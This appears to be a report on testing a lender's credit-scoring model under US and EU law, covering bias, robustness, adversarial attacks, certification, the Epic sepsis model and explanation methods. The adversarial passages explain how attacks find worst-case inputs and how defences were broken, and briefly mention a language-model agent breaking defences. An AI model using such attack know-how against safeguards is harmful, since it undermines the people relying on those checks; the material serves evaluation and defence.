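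They also found mathematical limits on how far a firm can reduce disparity at a given accuracy, and computational limits on finding the best model efficiently. But they describe these limits as weak in a formal sense. A lender could cite them to explain why it missed the best possible alternative, but not to excuse failing to search for one. The most useful record would list the models the lender tried and compare the final candidates on new applicants.

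### American law at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped asking lenders for such a search. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed them to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The order could not repeal any statute, but it changed what agencies pursue. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the CFPB was telling Congress it no longer used disparate impact in fair-lending supervision or enforcement and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

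The CFPB then changed Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 1977 the regulation had included language indicating that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. A final rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes that language and states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree. They have no duty to defer to the CFPB's interpretation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

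Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An American mortgage lender therefore has a clear reason under federal law to look for alternatives. For a lender offering small consumer loans, like the one in the example, the reason to do so would depend mainly on state law and how courts read ECOA.

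Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but the AI company xAI sued and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's argument that the law made developers use race and sex "when building and using" their models. This objection is strong against group thresholds but weaker against a lender that compares two models, neither of which takes race as an input.

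Colorado repealed the law before the court ruled on the point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement, signed on 14 May, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. Instead, it requires notices, explanations and a chance of human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's October draft rules kept that date despite objections from business, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Enforcement could start later, because a court order that paused enforcement of the old law also covers its replacement while xAI seeks an injunction.

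A lender in Colorado will then have to tell refused applicants what part the model played, but the new law does not require the lender to test the model for bias. The state's discrimination laws still apply to the refusal, and the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

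## What does a robustness test establish, and does the result hold in use?

The figures so far describe how the lender's model performed on applications received during the trial. Robustness concerns how it will perform on later applications, which will include forms with mistakes, applicants from a new region or a worse economic year, and people who have worked out how to raise their score. A test on one of these gives little evidence of how the model will perform on the others.

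### What Article 15 leaves open

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the AI Act concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, while paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit the system's vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets this as a distinction between accidental and intentional causes. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, with "non-adversarial robustness" referring to noise and shifts in the data and "adversarial robustness" to deliberate attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 puts both under "cybersecurity", because it counts accidental threats as cyber threats. Engineers whom a compliance officer asks to "test robustness" may therefore report on one paragraph when the officer needs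 evidence for the other.

The required level is also unclear. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, and paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is stricter for accidents, perhaps because faults are mostly within the provider's control. That explanation fits a database crash better than a recession, since a lender has no more control over a recession than over fraudsters. The duty to be "as resilient as possible" also has limits, because Articles 8 and 9 still refer to the state of the art and accept some residual risk.

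The Act does not define "robustness" or "lifecycle", or specify how to measure whether a system performs "consistently". One candidate is the variance of accuracy over time, but a model with a constant 40% error rate would score very well on that. Testers usually measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered inputs, so a provider can pick the accuracy metric that drops least, a possibility the paper calls "robustness hacking".

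The Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Suppose the connection to the credit bureau fails and the lender's software fills in "0" for missed payments. The model works as designed but approves people it should refuse. No test of the model alone would reveal the problem. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. Article 15 suggests backup or fail-safe plans, which here could mean sending applications to a loan officer until the connection is restored.

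*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the article into seven checks. Five are tests: stress testing, drift detection, fault injection, red teaming (having people attack the system) and checking that confidence scores match results. The other two are controls, spare components and a way to hand over to a human. The list is useful for planning, but several of the checks record only whether somebody ran a test, and none sets a pass mark.

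### Noisy inputs

The simplest robustness test is to introduce errors into the inputs and count how many decisions change. The lender could take its 2,000 trial applications, shift each stated income by up to 5% at random, delete some job start dates and score everything again. Suppose 120 decisions change, of which 75 were right before and 45 were wrong. Accuracy falls only from 86.5% to 85%, but 6% of applicants receive a different answer because of clerical errors. If 80 of the 120 belong to group B, the errors change that group's decisions twice as often, possibly because more of its members score close to 70.

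Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built the standard version of this test for images in 2019. Their ImageNet-C data set applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. A common image classifier labelled about 76% of the clean pictures correctly, but about 39% of the damaged ones. A 2022 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, reached about 68% on the damaged pictures.

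These are averages over the kinds of damage the tester thought of. Random testing can also support a statement about a single case. If 1,000 random alterations of one application never change the decision, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such alterations would. That is reassuring about typing errors, but it doesn't protect against an applicant who deliberately searches for an alteration that changes the decision.

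### Another place, another year

Distribution shift means that the people a model is used on differ from those in its training and test data. A test for it uses data from another place or a later time. The lender could train the model on all but the last year of its records and test it on that year, which is a harder test than using borrowers drawn at random from all years.

A model's accuracy can drop sharply on data from a new source. WILDS, a collection of tests for this problem that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes the task of spotting tumour tissue in microscope images. A standard model was right 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70% of the time on images from a hospital that had supplied none.

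Accuracy alone can fail to reveal a shift in the data. Suppose the lender expands into a region where 40% of group B's applicants would repay instead of 50%, and the model still approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. Accuracy in group B falls only from 85% to 84%, but the share of approved borrowers who default rises from 18% to 25% because more of the applicants are defaulters. If the link between the inputs and repayment also changed, for instance because long job tenure no longer meant a secure job, the model's error rates would rise too.

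The closest evidence for lending comes from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), in which Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt compared models on 15 tasks in areas including credit, health and public policy. The gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data was closely related to how much the rate of the outcome had changed. Training methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap, but they reduced accuracy on familiar data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, so ordinary accuracy is some evidence of how well a model will perform elsewhere.

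A distribution shift test supports a claim about the places and periods in its data. It can't cover a future recession, though including data from the last one would help.

### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial test replaces random damage with a search. For an input x with correct answer y, the tester looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Here f is the model, L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The threat model consists of Δ and assumptions about what the attacker knows. In image research, Δ usually allows each colour value to change by at most a fixed amount ε, often 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people hardly notice. The search calculates which small change to each value would raise the loss most, takes a step in that direction, trims the result back into Δ and repeats.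 This finds a change in Δ that produces a high loss, but not necessarily the highest possible.

A robustness test that allows only tiny changes to every input makes little sense for the lender, because applicants cannot edit the credit bureau's records but can choose what to write on the form. If four fields are hard to verify and each has five plausible values, there are 625 possible versions of an application. The lender can score all 625 for every applicant in the trial to find exactly who could turn a refusal into an approval. If every version is refused, that proves the applicant could not have gained approval by choosing different plausible values for those fields. Images have far too many possible versions to check them all.

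Such an applicant may not count as an "unauthorised third party", since the lender invited the application. Lying on the form is plainly unauthorised. Choosing a longer repayment term because it scores better probably isn't, and a lender should want applicants to pay off debts to improve their scores.

A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this particular search found nothing, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness. To make this limit meaningful, RobustBench runs the same four strong attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record for accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% at an ε of 8/255. On the larger ImageNet set, it reached 62.12% at half that ε.

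Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who had set the earlier CIFAR-10 record the same year, also showed attacked images to people. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Models therefore shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. But the best of these models still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked images, after a decade of work on a problem with ten classes and a precise threat model.

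### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that none of the changes in Δ alters the model's answer for a particular input. Unlike a failed attack, it also covers any changes in Δ that future attacks might try.

Formal verification applies the model's own arithmetic to ranges instead of single values, for example an income between €1,950 and €2,050. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer of a neural network could take, passes those ranges to the next layer, and ends with a range for the score. If the bottom of that range is 70 or more, no permitted change can turn the approval into a refusal.

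The ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track relationships between units or split the problem into cases. This takes more computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. If a verifier runs out of time, its result is inconclusive.

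In 2022, Bohang Zhang, Du Jiang and colleagues reported certifying correct answers for 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test images at the same ε of 8/255, using a network designed for certification. The score of 75.28% under attack came from a different model, so the two figures are not lower and upper bounds on one model's robustness. They still give a sense of how much more a provider can report if it counts failed attacks instead of proofs.

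Randomised smoothing scales to larger models. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter make many copies of an input, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and let the model vote. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, the vote cannot change for any alteration of the input shorter than

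R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and altering the input by δ moves the cloud. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the model switches its answer across a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The winner's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the alteration. It reaches one half, and the vote can flip, when ‖δ‖ equals σ Φ⁻¹(p).

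In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates a lower limit from samples. Claiming a lower limit of 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all give the same answer. Unlike a formal proof, the certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

The radius limits the total length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, each of which can be put on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.58 allows one value to change by 0.58, or all of them by about 0.0015 each, which is less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale. Brightening the whole picture by 1% of the scale is a change of length 3.9, far outside the certificate. Most small rotations and shifts of the frame also fall outside it. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the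 model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

For the lender, the radius depends on units. If one unit of income is €800 a month, a radius of 0.58 covers an income error of about €465, if nothing else on the form changes. Adding normally distributed noise to "number of missed payments" gives meaningless values such as 1.3, but variants of the method exist for counts and categories.

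A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. The lender's model wrongly refuses 50 people in group B who would repay, and each of those refusals might have an excellent certificate. Stability is not always desirable either, since a score that did not change after three new missed payments would be robust but of no use to the lender.

### Defences that later attacks broke

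Most published defences against adversarial examples lack certificates, and their record is poor. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven made the attacker's search harder without making the model more stable, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences, although many of the designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test properly.

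Each time, the designers had tested against standard attacks, which their defence disrupted, while later researchers used adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Even a fixed set of strong attacks exposes many overstated robustness claims. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

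An authority that reads "the attack failed" should therefore ask who attacked, for how long and with what knowledge of the defence. The answer will also go out of date. In 2025, a language-model agent that Carlini and colleagues built could break most of a set of simplified textbook defences but only a minority of those from real research code. Models have improved greatly since then, so a provider should expect skilled attacks to become cheaper. (Attacks on language models themselves have followed much the same course as the attacks on image classifiers.)

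### The sepsis alarm

A model can perform worse in use than in its developer's tests even when nobody attacks it. The best-known case is a model that Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sold to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

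In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, meaning a test by other people on other patients, from the University of Michigan's hospital. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. An alarm is meant to catch patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

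Epic disputed the study, saying it ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the company overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients first. A 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, which supports the idea that location mattered.

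A model's measured accuracy depends on when its predictions are made, as well as on which patients it is tested on. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in 2024 that the AUC was 0.87 if they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 if they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the result was close to chance. The model had partly been relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. Both the 0.87 and the 0.62 are correct, but only the 0.62 measures how well the model predicts sepsis in advance, which is what a hospital would be buying it to do.

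Testing at more sites does not always help. *Illusory Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Chekroud and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of schizophrenia drugs. Models predicted patients' outcomes well within the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in the others, even when they were trained on several trials at once.

The lender's random holdout resembles the within-trial test in that study, and its own lending trial resembles a validation at one hospital. If the lender sold the model to a bank in another country, neither test would show that the model worked there. Article 15 does not explicitly require external validation, but a provider that had never tried it would find it hard to argue that its system was "as resilient as possible".

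### What robustness costs

Robust training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, usually lowers ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 record holders for robustness in 2024 classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary models exceed 99%. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off is inevitable. Some of it may come from a shortage of training data or weaknesses in present methods. Providers still have to work with those methods, though, and the Act requires both accuracy and robustness.

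Training a model for robustness may also reduce its accuracy more for some classes than for others. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network for robustness on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 93% of unaltered car pictures but only 65% of unaltered cat pictures. Under attack, the figures were 67% for cars and 17% for cats. These results don't concern people, but Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that attackers could change a model's answers more easily for some demographic groups than for others.

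Suppose the lender closes the loophole by deleting the four unverifiable fields. One of them recorded regular rent payments, which were the main evidence in favour of some applicants with short credit histories. The model now refuses 20 more people who would repay, all of them in group B. Accuracy drops by only one point, to 85.5%, but the true positive rate for group B drops from 90% to 86%. At this sample size, the gap between the groups could be as large as seven points, so the model no longer passes the equivalence test with a tolerance of five. Verifying the rent payments would cost more, but the lender would not have to choose between closing the loophole and passing the equivalence test.

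A model's fairness, like its accuracy, can fail to transfer to new settings. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that corrections to models that read chest X-rays closed gaps between groups on the original data but did not reliably keep them closed at other hospitals. A bias report should therefore come with a shift test that recalculates the figures for each group in each new place and period.

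### Retraining and monitoring

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on recent data, but once the trial is over, new records cover only approved borrowers. In the trial, 89% of the people the model would approve repaid, compared with 65% of all applicants. A new model trained only on approved borrowers would probably overestimate repayment among the kind of people the old model rejected, with no data on them to reveal the error.

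Article 15(4) covers such feedback loops, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. The lender's model stays fixed between versions, so it seems to fall outside. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may still have to address feedback under Article 15(1), because feedback affects accuracy over the system's life. They seem right, since a lender that retrains its model every quarter has much the same loop as one whose model learns every night. The cheaper kind of trial, in which the lender approves a random tenth of the people the model would refuse, would also weaken the loop if the lender kept the trial running.

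Monitoring has to cope with delay. If the loans run for a year, the lender learns this January's true error rates next January. Until then it can watch the inputs. Banks commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of people in each band now (a) with the share at the time of the test (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. In the lender's trial, 51% of applicants had been in their job for more than two years. Suppose this falls to 41%, entirely because 200 of the 300 people in group B with long tenure lose their jobs and find new ones. The PSI for tenure is 0.04, which counts as little change. But if the model approves 90% of people with long tenure and 40% of the rest, as in the earlier example, approvals in group B fall from 550 to 450 and the impact ratio falls from 0.72 to 0.59.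 To detect this, the lender would have to calculate the PSI separately for each group, which would again require ethnic data.

The sepsis model also faced a sudden shift when COVID-19 arrived. A study of 24 American hospitals found that daily alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. It could do so because someone was monitoring the model and had the authority to act, and a test report written before release could not have provided that monitoring or authority.

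The Act requires the technical documentation to include a plan for monitoring after release. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the lender's duties begin.

### Standards for robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, and its parts roughly follow the kinds of test above. Part 1 gives background on existing methods. Europe adopted it in December 2023 as a technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2 covers proofs and, according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, explains how to "select, apply and manage formal methods". Part 3, on statistical methods, reached the draft stage with DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). A provider that cites the series still has to choose the threat model and the pass mark. If its credit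 model consists of decision trees, as many do, the series applies only loosely.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard that covers attacks, went out for public enquiry in May 2026. It has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. It states that its measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another if it justifies this in its documentation. The 2026 amendments also added a rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. This rule does not extend to accuracy or robustness, and a model that the lender builds for its own use probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience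 Act anyway.

Less standards material is available for errors, faults and shifts, where the Act's wording is strictest. In February 2026, the ETUC newsletter described a single draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as nearly ready to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité listed the transparency standard under that number. DIN now lists accuracy and robustness as separate parts of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, Parts 4 and 5. It gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects and lists no draft for either. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC had decided to speed up its work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

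The public enquiry on the quality management standard EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026, and the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, the robustness standard's enquiry would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for the lender to have a presumption of conformity when its duties begin on 2 December.

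## What explanations does the law require, and which techniques could supply them?

Bias and robustness tests measure how a model treats many people, but a rejected loan applicant and the loan officer who has to defend the rejection want to know about one decision. Several laws require explanations, though they differ in who receives one and what it must cover.

| Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Legal source | Applies from |
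|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the system | How to interpret its output | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorities | How the system works in general | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |
| A person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear |
| A consumer applying for credit | The logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 |
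| A person subject to an automated decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | 25 May 2018 |
| A refused applicant in the United States | The specific main reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | Long established |

### Staff, authorities and applicants

The duty in the European Commission's *Article 13* to help staff interpret a score may not require an explanation technique. Telling a loan officer that about 66 in 100 applicants with a score of 66 repay their loans would help the officer interpret the score, although it would not show why a particular applicant got 66.

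Applicants have a separate right under the European Commission's *Article 86* to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision. The decision must have relied on a high-risk system from Annex III, had legal or similarly significant effects and, in the applicant's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is uncertain when this right begins. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the 2026 postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system yet qualifies.

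Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. That right covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can also state their view and ask for a review. Górski is probably right about the score, but the words "to the extent" mean that Article 86 could still apply to other parts of a lending decision. For example, if the lender refused someone because a separate high-risk system had raised a concern unrelated to creditworthiness, the directive might not cover that part of the decision.

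The GDPR right is older but narrower, since it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The lender cannot safely avoid it by having a loan officer confirm each score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's Court of Justice, in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, treated a credit score as an automated decision where the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. That score came from an outside agency, but the same reasoning could extend to an officer who almost always follows the lender's own model.

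American lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that someone "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary requires lenders to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. Lenders need not explain how each reason counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

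### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice (CJEU) gave its most detailed ruling on these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the agency had reached its assessment, she learned only that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score she received indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

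An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give the woman it had scored the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

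The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated.

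The Court said that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the lender, that might be "with two years in your job, you would have been approved". This is only a suggestion about one kind of case, so a lender that sends just one such sentence is taking a risk. Listing the data used as well would be safer. The words "actually applied" create another difficulty, because many explanation techniques only approximate the model, and the approximation can be wrong.

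The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. The lender could use this procedure to protect its exact formula, but not to refuse all explanation. The procedure gives applicants limited protection, because many will not go to an authority or a court over a small loan.

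### Models simple enough to read

Developers can avoid the need for a separate explanation technique by building an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, a short decision tree or a small regression model. Someone with the right training can follow the model's calculation from the inputs to the score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, because a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would have to be the model itself.

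Suppose the lender replaces its model with a scorecard that awards up to 100 points and keeps the threshold of 70. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, has missed one payment and has been in her job for eight months. She gets 64 points.

| | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (up to 25) | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Missed payments (up to 30) | 16 | 20 | 26 |
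| Time in job (up to 20) | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| Existing debts (up to 25) | 22 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 64 | 65 | 71 |

The points show exactly how the scorecard reached 64, but choosing the main reason still requires a comparison. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's largest shortfall is in job tenure, where she is six points below average. Compared with applicants who just passed, it is in missed payments, where she is ten points below average. The commentary on Regulation B mentions both comparisons as acceptable. With only four inputs, the notice would list tenure and missed payments either way, but with 30, the choice of comparison could determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

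Simple models have drawbacks too. They may predict less accurately, although the difference is often small on tabular data such as loan records. Górski cites research suggesting that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, partly because their staff can work with them. But an applicant may not understand a model that a specialist can read, and a scorecard with 200 lines is hard for anyone to follow.

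### Shapley values

A scorecard gives each input its own points, but in most machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the others, so there are no separate points to read. Shapley values still assign each input a share of the credit for an output, a type of explanation called feature attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among the players who had earned them together.

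A separate toy model has two inputs, income and debt, and an average score of 50. It gives one applicant a score of 80. To measure income alone, the method pairs her income with many other people's debts and averages the resulting scores. If this gives 70, and doing the same with her debt and other people's incomes gives 40, the credit for each input depends on which one the method fixes first.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
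|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +20 (from 50 to 70) | +10 (from 70 to 80) |
| Debt, then income | +40 (from 40 to 80) | −10 (from 50 to 40) |
| Average | +30 | 0 |

The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over the orders. The two values add up to 30, the difference between her score and the average score.

Debt is given a contribution of zero, even though the model uses it. On its own, the applicant's debt lowers her expected score by ten points. Once the model also has her income, adding her debt raises the expected score by ten, perhaps because high earners with large loans have usually kept up their payments. A loan officer who saw "debt: 0" might assume that her debt made no difference, but without the debt information her expected score would be 70 instead of 80.

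For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so exact calculation is often too slow. SHAP, the method and software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

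SHAP values are attractive mainly because they always add up, and because Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares. Although these conditions make the division consistent, a SHAP value is not a guide to action. It generally depends on all the inputs, so it does not show what would happen if one of them changed, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* explains (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). The exception is an additive model, such as the scorecard, in which each value is the person's points for that input minus the average points for it. For the applicant with 64 points, the values would be +3 for income, −4 for missed payments, −6 for tenure and +6 for debts.

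### LIME

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it. For the applicant with 64 points, it would generate several thousand altered copies of her application, have the lender's model score each one, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a short linear formula g to those scores by minimising

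Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The coefficients of g form the explanation, such as "each €100 of monthly income adds one point".

The result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the tester chooses. Suppose the scorecard gives 8 points for up to two years in a job and 20 points for more than that. If the altered copies stay within a few months of her eight months, LIME finds that tenure has no effect. If they range up to four years, it fits a rising line through the jump and suggests that every extra month helps. In reality, she would gain nothing for the next 16 months and then 12 points at once. Neither explanation would tell her about the two-year threshold, which is what she most needs to know.

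### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation says which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to help people understand and contest decisions without opening the model. The method searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and that the model would approve:

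minimise Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ÷ sⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≥ 70

Dividing by sⱼ, the typical spread of input j, makes months and euros comparable. (The original version replaced the condition with a penalty for missing the target score, and raised the penalty until the search came close enough.)

The applicant needs six more points. Just over two years in her job would bring her score to 76, an income of €2,500 would bring it to 71, and a record without the missed payment would bring it to 78. She can't undo the missed payment, so the lender should exclude that option for its advice to be useful. If the typical spreads are 20 months for tenure and €400 for income, waiting 16 months has a distance of 0.8 and earning €500 more has a distance of 1.25, so the search selects tenure. With a spread of €700 for income, the search would select income instead. Both explanations are true, and the lender determines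 which one she receives by choosing the spreads.

A true statement about the model can still be bad advice. Günther and colleagues describe a case in which a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that the advice still holds. But she is now 34, earns more and may have saved more than $14,000, and in a complex model any of these differences could change the decision.

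Their remedy is to attach an "explanation card" with the limits of the advice. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The card's advice is to open a savings account and save 100 marks, which works only if the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. The card can't guarantee that the advice will still work when the applicant returns, because the lender may retrain its model before then.

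Counterfactuals can also hurt the lender by revealing loopholes. An applicant might learn, for example, that a different entry in a field nobody verifies would have won approval.

### Which technique fits which duty

The techniques answer different questions, so a provider may need several.

| Duty | Main question | Techniques that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Should I rely on this score? | A readable model, or Shapley values alongside known error rates |
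| Article 11 and Annex IV | How does the model behave overall? | A readable model, or summaries over many people |
| Article 86, Consumer Credit Directive and GDPR | Why was I refused, and what would have changed it? | The main factors plus a counterfactual |
| ECOA and Regulation B | What were the main reasons? | Shortfalls against a comparison group, including Shapley values |

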